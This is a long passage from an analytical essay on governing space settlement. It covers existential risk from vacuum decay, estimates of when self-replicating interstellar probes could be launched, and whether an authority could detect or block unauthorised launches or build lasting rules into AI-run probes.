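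The systems' behaviour may not be independent either. Suppose an identical AI runs every settlement, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its design contains a flaw that would eventually lead it to cause the disaster. The total risk is then 1 per cent, however many settlements there are. If a thousand settlements had separately designed AIs, each with its own 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, at least one would almost certainly have it. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* makes this point in a footnote, and suggests that advanced civilisations might also converge on the same moral views. Stone thinks this convergence may be one of the best reasons to be less alarmed, since civilisations would only need to agree not to do anything that might destroy everyone.

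A probability of one in a million can therefore mean two different things. It may mean that about one settlement in a million will cause the disaster, in which case a galaxy of settlements is doomed. Or it may mean that we are almost certain no settlement would cause it, with one chance in a million that we have misjudged all of them. The total risk then stays at one in a million, however many settlements there are. People who give a tiny probability for something nobody has ever done usually can't say which they mean.

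Stone's argument also depends on time, since even a small risk of disaster becomes a near certainty if it continues for long enough. This is true of a constant risk but not of one that falls quickly. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, civilisation would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. But the risk could instead grow, because it is hard to make everyone forget how to cause a disaster.

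p depends on why anyone would start vacuum decay. A settlement that did so would be among the first to die, so it would have nothing to gain. An accident is also unlikely if the process needs an arrangement as precise as Strumia calculates. Stone thinks the most likely motive is to end suffering on a vast scale, and a government that tortured billions might well provoke someone to do it. A settlement that threatened to start vacuum decay in order to extort others might also end up carrying out its threat.

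### Could settlements get out of reach?

A bubble that started early could still reach settlements moving apart at close to light speed. A commenter on Stone's essay added that civilisation might then survive only as a thin shell of ships and settlements, forever moving outwards ahead of the bubble as it engulfed everything behind them.

Distance protects settlements more if the bubble starts late or far from Earth. By Ord's figures, if settlers left now at close to light speed, a bubble that started on Earth in a billion years would never catch those in the outermost fifth of the reachable galaxies. By Olson's way of counting, if settlers travelled at nearly light speed halfway to the edge of the reachable universe and started a bubble on arrival, it would eventually fill about an eighth of the reachable universe.

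A settlement in a distant galaxy therefore couldn't destroy all the others, though it could destroy an enormous number of them. The Local Group has no such protection, so a bubble that began anywhere in it would destroy all of it.

### Does spreading out make humanity safer?

A common argument for settling space is that a civilisation on many worlds could survive the loss of one. Ord accepts this for risks such as asteroids, but in a passage quoted in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, he says that settlement also increases the risks nobody can defend against. A civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century.

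Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of dying out from a local disaster and a one-in-a-million chance of starting something that kills everyone. With N settlements, the chance that everyone dies from either cause is roughly 0.1ᴺ + N/1,000,000.

| Settlements | Everyone dies separately | One kills everyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
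| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 63% | 63% |

In this example, six settlements are safest, and a thousand are no safer than three. If the universal risk were a thousand times smaller, the safest number would rise only to nine. Wanting a backup is therefore a reason to found a few settlements, perhaps all in the solar system, but not to settle a galaxy. The example assumes that local disasters happen independently. If one war or plague could affect several settlements, the same protection would require more settlements or greater distances between them.

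The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settlement would reduce the risk of extinction enough to matter. He is arguing against the view that preventing extinction now is overwhelmingly important because humanity could have a very long future. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent a century, humanity could expect to survive only about nine more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add one more. Humanity could expect a very long future only if we are living in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls sharply and stays low. Some people expect settlement to end that period.

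Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that some settlements would probably last even if most did not. Like Danaher, he expects little war between distant worlds, because people who rarely interact have little to fight about. Hostile AI systems, computer viruses and dangerous ideas can travel at light speed, but they need someone to receive them. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape these dangers, and would cut off contact. If there were enough settlements, even a small surviving minority could have an enormous future.

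A commenter objected that a hostile AI would not need anyone to listen, because it could send a probe. Rendall answered that the AI would need a strange motive to hunt down hermits, and that defenders who saw the probe coming would probably have the advantage. This reply is reasonable if defence is strong and the hermits keep a lookout, which a settlement that had given up modern technology could not do.

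Rendall concedes that isolation may not help against vacuum decay, so his argument and Ord's are more compatible than they first appear. More settlements mean more chances that one survives, unless it is physically possible to destroy everyone at once. In that case, they mean more chances that one destroys all the others, including the isolated ones. This would give further support to Thorstad's doubt about settlement, because expansion itself would create the risk that prolongs the time of perils.

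Someone who cares mainly about how much of space is settled may still want to expand. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that such a disaster is possible, and that uncontrolled settlement would then make it certain. A billion settlements would have a 75 per cent chance of lasting, which by that measure is far better than six settlements that are almost sure to last. By the same measure, control would be worthwhile only if it removed the danger while sacrificing less than a quarter of the value of expansion. Someone who cares most about avoiding extinction would sacrifice far more.

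## How soon could anyone launch probes to other stars and galaxies?

An authority can stop a launch only if it exists beforehand, so the time left to create one depends on when somebody could first build and launch a self-replicating probe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy still within reach. They gave no date because they wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens. They assumed only that AI and self-replicating machines will be available within the next few millennia, because brains and cells show that nature can make both.

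### Six hours of sunlight

Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet, throw the rock into space and turn it into mirrors orbiting the Sun. The mirrors send power back, which speeds up the digging. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power. A tenth of that power lifts rock, and the rest is used for processing or wasted. Half the rock becomes mirrors half a millimetre thick, and each batch takes five years to reach its orbit and start working.

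Each square metre of mirror at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 kilowatts of sunlight. On these figures, that is enough to lift about a tonne of rock a year, which can be made into some 130 square metres of new mirror. Energy is plentiful, so growth is limited mainly by the five-year wait before the rock becomes working mirror. The mirrors cover only one square kilometre after five years, about 670 after ten, and more than 200,000 after fifteen. Their area then settles into doubling every eight or nine months. Mercury is used up after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

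The finished swarm powers fixed launchers such as coilguns, which use long rows of electromagnets to accelerate a projectile, so a probe needs fuel only to brake at its destination. Each probe carries a replicator, which builds copies of itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI, and note that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with about the energy of a hand grenade, so they plan for 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds.

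| How the probe brakes | Speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies | Swarm output needed | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket, slowed by the expansion of space | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

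The six-hour figure refers only to the energy needed for the launches. Actually launching 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours would be absurd, because it would mean 70,000 launches a second. A coilgun as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate each probe at 40,000 times Earth's gravity, more than a guided artillery shell endures. The figure also leaves out the energy needed to build the guns. But if the launches were spread over a thousand years, one probe would leave about every 20 seconds, and the delay would hardly matter on a journey of billions of years.

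*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote for Forethought, estimates that launching probes to ten billion galaxies would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. That figure covers only the kinetic energy of a single one-kilogram probe per galaxy, and assumes a perfectly efficient launcher, no braking fuel and no spares.

### Which assumptions matter

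Several of Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions are cautious. They ignore magnetic sails, which would slow a probe by dragging against the target galaxy's magnetic field. They also assume mirrors far thicker than necessary, and aiming at clusters of galaxies instead of single ones could cut the energy required by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

Other assumptions are generous. The one they call their weakest is that a fission rocket extracts 90 per cent of the energy in its uranium, while current reactor designs could reach a little over half. At 50 per cent, the probe would weigh about a hundred times as much, but the time needed to collect the launch energy would rise only from half an hour to two days.

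They don't discuss the decay of nuclear fuel in flight. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a probe at half of light speed would lose half its fuel in about 400 million light-years, a tenth of the way to the most distant galaxies on their list. The tritium in their fusion rocket has a half-life of 12 years and would decay long before the probe reached another galaxy. Helium-3 is stable and yields about as much energy, but the fleet would need billions of tonnes of it, presumably from a giant planet.

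Heat is a bigger problem for the swarm, because it would slow the last years of digging much as it would slow a factory that doubled every month. But launching the probes doesn't take a whole swarm, since one per cent of it could supply the energy for the fusion fleet in 25 days. On their growth curve, enough rock for that one per cent has left Mercury nearly five years before the planet runs out. Digging could stop then, although the last mirrors would still take five years to start working. The asteroids are cold and easy to lift material from, and they would supply enough for one per cent of a swarm with slightly thinner mirrors.

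The 30-gram replicator is the assumption that matters most. The 500-tonne alternative comes from a 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as an upper limit. The replicator's mass matters even more to someone who only wants to leave the solar system. By their rocket formula, a 30-gram replicator travelling to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed would need about 70 grams of fusion rocket to stop. Ignoring the difficulty of building an engine that small, the launch would take about 12 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. Launching a 500-tonne replicator at the same speed would take more energy than humanity uses in a year.

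The earliest date a probe could leave depends mainly on how small a self-copying machine can be, and very little on Dyson swarms. No self-copying machine of any size exists yet, though a paper on the search for aliens is titled *Self-replicating probes are imminent*.

### How AI could shorten the wait

The wait could be much shorter than the "next few millennia" if AI took over research. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and his co-author estimated in 2025 that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, from a much lower base. Once AI matched the whole human effort, which they think likely within two decades, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI rate. A 600-fold rise over ten years would be enough to fit a century of progress, at the recent pace, into that decade. In their conservative case, AI effort grows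 fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

Experiments are the obvious bottleneck, since extra thinking doesn't make metal corrode faster. The paper allows for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, and still finds a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. That allowance is a guess, and it may be too small for interstellar probes, because someone has to show that a machine will start up and work after forty years in the cold. A group willing to accept failures could skip the test and send a hundred probes.

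A probe builder also needs industry. According to *The industrial explosion*, AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers alone, mostly by running organisations better and making each worker more productive. Robots that build robots would then take over the work. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* adds a later phase of atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines assemble products molecule by molecule. Nobody knows how fast self-replicating robots could double in number. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, but Forethought discusses a case for doubling every week.

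Humanity uses about a ten-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. Energy use could double about 13 times before it matched that sunlight, and 44 times before it matched the Sun's total output. Industry might leave Earth well before the thirteenth doubling, because nuclear power stations producing 1% as much energy as the sunlight would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

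| Doubling time | 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | All of it | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, close to today's economy | 130 years | 260 years | 880 years |
| 6 years | 40 years | 80 years | 260 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 7 months | 13 months | 4 years |
| 1 week | 7 weeks | 3 months | 10 months |

The table assumes that no shortage or war ever stops growth. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after superhuman AI agents begin inventing technology. Her timescale fits the bottom two rows much better than the others. Denain and Ho want people to think harder about what building a Dyson sphere would take.

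### Could someone win before anyone leaves?

Stone expects that the competition for humanity's long-term future will probably be over before anyone reaches another star. He describes three stages in which someone could take control, first of Earth with AI or self-replicating machines, then of the Solar System with a Dyson swarm, and finally of the galaxy by settling it fastest. He thinks events on Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the swarm stage about 30, which leaves almost nothing to be decided by the race to settle the galaxy.

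Stone expects somebody to start building a swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives, and to take 20 to 60 years to finish it. Asked by a commenter about the construction time, he said that he had reworked Armstrong and Sandberg's model to include asteroids, closer orbits and refining costs, and that the 20-to-60-year range was his subjective opinion.

He thinks the swarm matters more than the stars because it is the quicker way to reach them. Without one, a group heading for Alpha Centauri would need rockets, which would struggle to arrive within a century, or a laser that a rival with more energy could block. Capturing the Sun's energy first would let a group send probes to thousands of stars.

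Stone also thinks that a small head start would grow into a huge one. In his example, a company spends 500 million dollars to start a swarm, and a rival that notices four years later has to spend 40 billion to catch up. He is only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, and even then not for long.

Starting first gives a limited advantage, because if both swarms grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. At Armstrong and Sandberg's pace, a one-year lead makes the first swarm about 2.7 times as large as the second. If neither side interfered with the other, the leader would end up with 73 per cent of the Sun's output, and its rival could launch a great many probes with the remaining 27 per cent. To gain control, the leader would have to stop its rival by attacking it or, as Stone suggests, building closer to the Sun and shading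 the rival's collectors.

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubted that the swarm stage adds much. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with 60 per cent of the world's output keeps that share. But if a larger economy grows faster because it can pay for more research, its share keeps rising. Davidson guessed that there is enough room for growth on Earth for one power to gain a decisive advantage without going to space, though he said he might be wrong.

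Another commenter pointed out that anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on the ground, so every power with the technology would be racing to grow and none would let a rival get a year ahead. Stone answered that a weaker power could put all its resources into space and overtake a leader that was busy on Earth. A sceptic replied that getting from today's scattered, underfunded research to a self-copying factory in deep space would take a project larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

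If Stone or Davidson is right, whoever wins the earlier contest will decide who may leave. An authority that only policed launches would come too late to matter, unless no one wins that contest and several powers reach the swarm stage together.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

People might be able to launch probes long before they want to. Carl Shulman argued in 2018 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that settling other planets would cost a lot and return little in the short run. Self-copying robots that build solar panels would at first earn more on Earth. Even people who wanted a refuge from disaster would do better with a base in Antarctica or under the sea. Space would become attractive when industry started to run out of sunlight and materials on Earth.

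An investor in an interstellar mission would also have to wait decades for a return. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and its first useful message might arrive about 50 years after launch. At 7 per cent interest, money due in 50 years is worth about 3 per cent of its face value today. Shulman still expects the mission to be profitable, because a star's energy is at least 10²⁵ times what the trip uses, and settlers could send home research, designs and entertainment that take a lot of computing to produce.

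That calculation changes during an industrial explosion. If capital at home doubled every year, a 50-year investment would have to return a million billion times its cost to match that growth. Commercial launches would therefore wait until growth slowed, which is also when Hanson's competitive colonists set out. Investors would also need the settlers to honour their obligations. If the settlers only became new trading partners, everyone at home would benefit, so nobody would have much reason to pay for the mission.

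All this may deter investors, but it is less likely to deter people who want to escape a government or spread a creed, since they don't need a profit. They are also the people a launch authority would worry about most.

### Where the space industry stands

No space activity in 2026 comes close to a self-copying factory. NASA flew its crewed Artemis II mission in April, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gives 2027 or 2028 as NASA's planned date for a crewed Moon landing. Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) puts the space economy at 613 billion dollars in 2025. Kulu's *In Space Economy 2025* (2025) surveyed companies that hope to make things or provide services in orbit, and found few demonstrations there, disappointing revenue and signs of a possible investment bubble. The British company Space Forge has reported progress in making semiconductor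 materials in orbit, but building self-copying probes would require machines that can make other machines.

Computing may bring heavy industry to space before manufacturing does. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* quotes Elon Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. The main attraction is that solar panels in the right orbit get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. Others doubt the plans. In a June 2026 piece on Brookings' *Space Exploration* page, Lauren Tokos wrote of a "feasibility gap".

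In an interview for Murphy's *Forecast 2050*, Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital-computing company Starcloud, said he expects computing to be by far the biggest part of the space economy in 25 years. He expects material from the Moon and asteroids to be in use in 20 to 30 years, which is probably not a pessimistic estimate, since he has every reason to be optimistic. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017), Philip Metzger and colleagues thought that mostly self-replicating machines could build a space industry of millions of tonnes within a few decades, starting from a small launch, but nobody had landed the first of those machines by 2026.

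Armstrong and Sandberg's plan calls for a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, but there would be no point in launching them yet, because the machines they would power don't exist. The price of launches is a smaller obstacle. SpaceX's list prices for its Falcon 9 rocket work out at roughly 3,000 to 4,000 dollars per kilogram in low Earth orbit. At one kilogram per square metre, the panels would weigh 1,000 tonnes, more than twice as much as the International Space Station, and would cost 3 to 4 billion dollars to put there. Landing them on Mercury might cost 10 or 20 times as much, which is still less than Apollo cost in today's money.

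The United States could soon have about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, as Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss in a 2026 Forethought podcast. They also discuss what an early leader in space industry would gain, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Using material from space would eventually weaken American control of launches, because a factory on an asteroid wouldn't depend on rockets from Earth.

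### Years or centuries?

Several decades seems the most reasonable guess for the time between transformative AI and the first interstellar launch, but nobody can safely rule out a few years. A launch that soon would require robots that doubled in number within months and builders who trusted their probes without long tests. A gap of centuries seems unlikely. Even if robots doubled only every six years, industry would reach the limits of Earth within 40 to 80 years, and the people most eager to leave might launch sooner. The gap would last centuries only if AI never learned to run factories without people, self-replicating machinery turned out to be huge, or governments held everyone back.

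A few years would be too short for an ordinary treaty. Governments spent nine years negotiating the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it took another 12 to come into force. They would therefore have to agree on an authority before transformative AI arrived, while departures still seemed remote. Otherwise the country or company with the best AI would probably set the rules alone, which might well create a singleton that others had not agreed to. For this reason, MacAskill and his co-author want work on property rules for off-world resources to begin now.

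A wait of several decades before anyone could launch probes would give governments time to negotiate. If the wait lasted for centuries, they would have little reason to start, and an authority they set up early would have to last longer than most states have.

An authority could also start somewhat late if the first ships were slow enough to overtake. A pursuer at 0.9c could leave 35 years after a ship bound for Proxima at 0.1c and still get there first, but if the first ship were fast, the pursuer would have to leave within months.

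## Could unauthorised launches be prevented?

The case for controlling departures assumes that someone at home could stop a launch. This would be easy today because few states and companies can put anything into orbit and none can send a working machine to another star. It will get harder as the equipment shrinks, and much harder once people can build it away from Earth.

### What a launch would give away

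In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, Millis (2011) calculated what it would take to send a 10-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri, stop it there and return data within 75 years of launch. A perfect launcher would use 3.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, about 0.7 per cent of the energy humanity produced in 2007. A nuclear rocket would use nearly 5 per cent and would weigh more than 500 tonnes at the start. Nobody could launch such a probe secretly in today's economy.

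Millis also considered a 25,000-tonne ship for 500 people that only has to escape the Sun's gravity. Because it would travel much more slowly than the probe, a perfectly efficient launcher would need less than a hundredth of the energy to launch it. Voyager 1 left on an ordinary rocket in 1977, with some help from the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn, but at its present speed it would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A ship that slow is hard to notice, but if the authority knew where it was going, it could send a faster ship to arrive first.

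A probe that is both light and fast would be the hardest to stop. A large wind turbine could generate enough energy in a year to accelerate a 100-gram probe, built around Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, to a tenth of light speed. The launcher would be harder to hide. A coilgun that accelerated the probe at 40,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be more than a million kilometres long, three times the distance to the Moon. A laser pushing on a reflective sail would need about 100 gigawatts for over an hour, even if the sail weighed nothing, which is more power than Germany's electricity grid supplies on average. An authority would want to license such lasers anyway, because they would make formidable weapons. But if somebody learned to build a fusion engine small enough for such a probe, the probe could launch itself at a total weight of about a third of a kilogram, with no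 large launcher to detect.

| What a launch needs | What an authority could check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Meter large users of power | Very light probes, or a much richer economy |
| Mass | Weigh and inspect cargo leaving Earth | Craft built in space |
| Industrial plant | License big lasers, fusion engines, nuclear fuel and self-copying machines | Self-copying machines that build the rest themselves |
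| Time in flight | Chase the craft, or get to its destination first | Fast craft, or a destination nobody knows |

As economies grow, it becomes harder to detect a launch from its energy use. After ten doublings, humanity would use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now, and Millis's 10-tonne probe would need about seven millionths of a year's supply. That is only five times the share of American energy that Space Shuttle launches used in their busiest year.

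### From launch sites to asteroids

On Earth, an authority would start by monitoring rockets, whose exhaust is hot enough for satellites to spot. But according to Secure World Foundation's *Verifying compliance constructs to constrain counterspace capabilities* (2024), only the United States has a system that detects missile launches worldwide, so an international authority would have to rely on American data or build its own system.

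Inspectors could also look inside the cargo. Fin Moorhouse notes in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) that satellite makers and launch companies already inspect almost every payload to avoid failures. But he guesses that hiding a single destructive device would currently be too easy, and a 100-gram probe would presumably be even easier to hide. A company might also launch from one of the few states outside the main space treaty, although Haqq-Misra expects that it would face political consequences.

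Heavy equipment may soon be common in orbit. Leicht argues in *Escape Velocity* that data centres in space are further along than most outsiders think. An authority can count parts launched from Earth at the launch site, but anything that factories make from asteroid material need not pass through one. The main asteroid belt has more than a million bodies at least a kilometre across, and a craft can escape from the smallest of these at less than walking pace.

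The remaining clue would be heat, since a factory has to get rid of nearly all the energy it uses. A plant that used a terawatt, about a twentieth of what humanity uses now, would give off nearly 7,000 times as much heat as a kilometre-wide asteroid in the main belt, which an infrared telescope should easily detect. A 100-megawatt plant on such an asteroid would give off less heat than the asteroid itself, but could still collect enough energy in five days to launch a 100-gram probe.

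### Could debris close the sky?

Moorhouse's study is mainly about whether debris in orbit could stop people leaving Earth in the next two decades or so. Debris might build up because nobody cleaned it away, or somebody might release it on purpose to block rivals, perhaps after sending their own machines into space.

His model treats a departing rocket as a target moving through a cloud. If the cloud holds n dangerous pieces per cubic metre, which move at speed v relative to a rocket with cross-section σ, and the rocket spends time T inside, then

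expected fatal hits = nσvT, and chance of getting through = e^(−nσvT).

He assumes that a rocket has a cross-section of 100 square metres and spends 500 seconds in the most crowded band, between 250 and 1,250 kilometres up. Judging by how rarely debris destroys satellites, about one launch in two million would fail today because of debris. Satellites face far more risk because they stay in the band for years.

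Accidental build-up of debris could get much worse through Kessler syndrome, in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators ignore disposal rules and nobody gets better at avoiding or removing debris. It could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites, but even if passing through them became 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now, 78 per cent of departing rockets would survive, and each successful launch would cost about 28 per cent more.

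Deliberate release is more worrying, because the attacker can choose the size of the grains. Moorhouse considers grains a millimetre across and about as dense as sand. If there were enough grains to hit each rocket fatally ten times on average, about 15,000 rockets would have to launch for an even chance that one got through. He puts the mass needed at 6,000 tonnes, but he makes two errors. He converts kilograms to tonnes incorrectly, which makes the figure ten times too low. He also counts only the 1,000 kilometres that the rocket travels, although about 5,000 kilometres of debris would stream past it in that time, which makes the figure five times too high. Correcting both gives roughly 12,000 tonnes, or 80 flights of a Starship carrying 150 tonnes each. That would cost about 12 billion dollars at his estimate of present prices, and a few hundred million by 2040 if prices fall as he expects,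 so he is still right that a determined state could probably afford it.

He nevertheless expects rockets to get through, because shielding helps much more than launching more of them. The number of launches needed grows exponentially with the expected number of fatal hits per rocket, whereas shielding has to improve only in proportion to it. If a rocket could expect 100 fatal hits, a shield that stopped 99 per cent of them would let more than a third of launches through. A thin outer sheet of metal shatters a grain that hits it at ten kilometres a second and spreads the fragments over the wall behind. On his assumptions, a gap of 20 centimetres and less than a centimetre of aluminium should stop even a one-centimetre grain. A rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would need 10 to 15 tonnes of metal, some of which the fuel tanks already provide. If an attacker found grains that didn't shatter, the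 rocket would need a solid wall weighing about 75 tonnes, more than twice as much as the empty rocket. Bigger rockets could carry such a wall more easily, since they have less surface area per tonne.

The attacker would also have to keep replacing the smallest grains, which fall back to Earth within days or months, while other states attacked its launch sites. Sending the grains from the Moon would be harder, because they would swing past Earth and out again unless something slowed them down. Moorhouse says he initially thought deliberate debris might matter a great deal for humanity's long-term future. He now thinks it matters much less, though the world probably still neglects it.

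Orbital debris would be a very poor way for an authority to stop people leaving Earth. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse imagines the world agreeing to fill Earth's orbits with debris because nobody could verify what rockets carried, and calls this possible but very implausible. The debris would wreck the satellites that the authority needed to watch for launches, and would not stop launches from the Moon or the asteroids. Weapons that target individual rockets would work better. A rocket climbing out of the atmosphere is large, bright and full of fuel, and Moorhouse suggests that armed forces probably already study how to stop missiles at that stage.

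### Controlling the Sun's energy

Stone argues that even after industry had left Earth, a group that controlled a basic Dyson swarm could deny interstellar travel to everyone else, mainly by blocking rivals' launch lasers and leaving them with slow rockets. The group could also chase any craft that escaped. In less than a millisecond, a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply enough energy to accelerate a one-tonne pursuer to 0.9c.

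This works best against large projects that need a lot of sunlight. A rival with a 100-gram probe could run its whole programme on so little power that the swarm's owner wouldn't notice the loss. The owner would still have to find hidden industry, and Stone doubts that anyone on Earth could do this reliably. Thin solar collectors are almost invisible edge-on, and the Sun's glare hides work on the far side of the Sun from Earth. Even asteroids hundreds of metres across are hard to find. But telescopes spread around the Sun would see the collectors from other angles and could watch the side hidden from Earth, and anybody who could build a swarm could easily build such telescopes.

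A group allowed to take most of the Sun's energy to police launches would also become something close to a singleton before anyone had agreed on the rules for leaving the solar system.

### One escape is enough

Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a single sustained failure to contain expansion could undo every success, and that the problem grows with the number of settlements, the distance between them and the level of technology. Other kinds of policing can tolerate some failures, such as a tax office missing 0.1 per cent of evaders, but a single self-replicating probe that gets past a launch authority can go on to found thousands of settlements.

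Suppose an authority stops each attempt with 99.9 per cent reliability, and 1,000 groups try independently. The chance that none escapes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 99.99 per cent reliability, it rises to 90 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that none escapes, the authority can miss no more than one attempt in 100,000.

Unauthorised launches would be much harder to prevent over a long delay. By Ord's figures, we would lose little by waiting a million years, but if one group tried to leave every decade, the authority would have to stop 100,000 attempts. Even if each attempt had only a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the authority would have about a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

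A reader who sided with the leavers asked Hanson what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape forever, when thousands of people a year get out of North Korea. Far fewer do now, perhaps a couple of hundred, but even that state has not stopped them all. The comparison is a little unfair, because a launch would require a 100-gigawatt laser. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because they need special materials and large plants that inspectors can watch. No private group has ever built one. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and in each case other governments had good reason to suspect what was coming. Detecting an attempt helps only if the authority is willing to stop it, and a powerful state could make stopping it very damaging.

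Real attempts would not be independent, either. An authority that caught one group could look for others using the same method, so its record might improve with practice. But if it had a blind spot, anyone who knew about it could use it, and the 99.9 per cent figure would not apply to their attempts.

### What makes the task easier

The number of attempts may be small. If only a dozen states and companies could build an interstellar probe, the authority would know who they all were. If each made one attempt, and the authority had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping any given attempt, it would have nearly a 99 per cent chance of stopping all twelve.

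An escaped probe still has to survive the trip, land, and build something from whatever it finds. If only one escaped probe in ten managed this, or if the authority caught nine out of ten on the way, the chance of no new settlement after 1,000 attempts would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent. Early probes would probably be slow and unreliable, which would make them easier to catch and more likely to fail. Millis also describes what he calls incessant obsolescence: newer ships will overtake any ship launched now, which discourages people from launching at all. This would deter groups that wanted to claim the best stars more than people who only wanted to get away.

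Lukas Finnveden thinks settling other stars is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI will come first, leaving plenty of time to find good solutions, provided that people have solved the problem of making such AI do what they intend. This is a reasonable hope for the first decades, when probes are expensive and few groups can build them, but a weaker one later. If self-copying machines become as common as computers, nearly everyone will be able to launch probes, and an authority that relied on only a dozen groups having that ability will need another method.

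### Would all heavy industry need watching?

Whether the guards that Forethought proposes would need to monitor every large industrial facility depends on the minimum resources needed to build and launch a probe at close to the speed of light, which could be very large or very small. If a working replicator has to weigh hundreds of tonnes, an authority could monitor only shipyards, nuclear fuel and a few very large power users. If it can weigh as little as 30 grams, monitoring heavy industry might not prevent launches, because a small workshop with a wind turbine might be able to build and launch a probe.

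For light probes, it would make more sense to control the unusual equipment: giant lasers and accelerators, small fusion engines, and above all the self-copying machines, which could build everything else. An authority might require all such machines to be programmed not to build certain designs. It would then need to check only their software, not what their owners made with them, which would be far less intrusive than inspecting every factory, and harder to abuse. Forethought similarly suggests different levels of strictness, tolerating a little tax evasion but requiring extremely robust checks against universal disasters.

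Somebody could avoid these restrictions by building a self-copying machine from scratch, so the authority would also have to search for unlicensed machines. On Earth, it would have to look inside ordinary buildings. In the asteroid belt, an infrared search could easily miss a machine that used less than about 100 megawatts.

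## Could control travel with the settlers?

An authority that cannot search every workshop for illegal probes could instead allow launches and build its rules into the probes. The simplest rules would be directives in the software of self-copying machines, such as a ban on building certain weapons, which every copy would inherit. Forethought's superintelligent guard could also apply its rules to situations nobody had foreseen and use force to uphold them. In both cases the round-trip delay would matter much less, because the enforcer would already be there. But the machine would have to keep the same purpose for thousands or millions of years with nobody from home to check on it.

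### Keeping a rule unchanged

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It could ban certain weapons, keep decisions democratic, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

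Storing the rules is the easy part. Suppose that damage flips one stored bit in a thousand every year. A guard whose program took up a terabyte would have eight billion wrong bits after the first year. If the guard kept 21 copies, compared them once a year and restored each bit to the majority's version, an error would survive only if at least 11 copies had the same bit flipped in the same year. The chance of that happening once in a billion years would be about three in a million, and two more copies would cut it more than 250-fold. The guard can protect its computing in a similar way, by running each step several times and keeping the most common answer.

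These figures are based on the assumption that errors strike the copies independently. A dust grain that destroyed a probe would destroy all 21 copies at once, but it would also prevent the settlement. After landing, the copies would be safer on different worlds.

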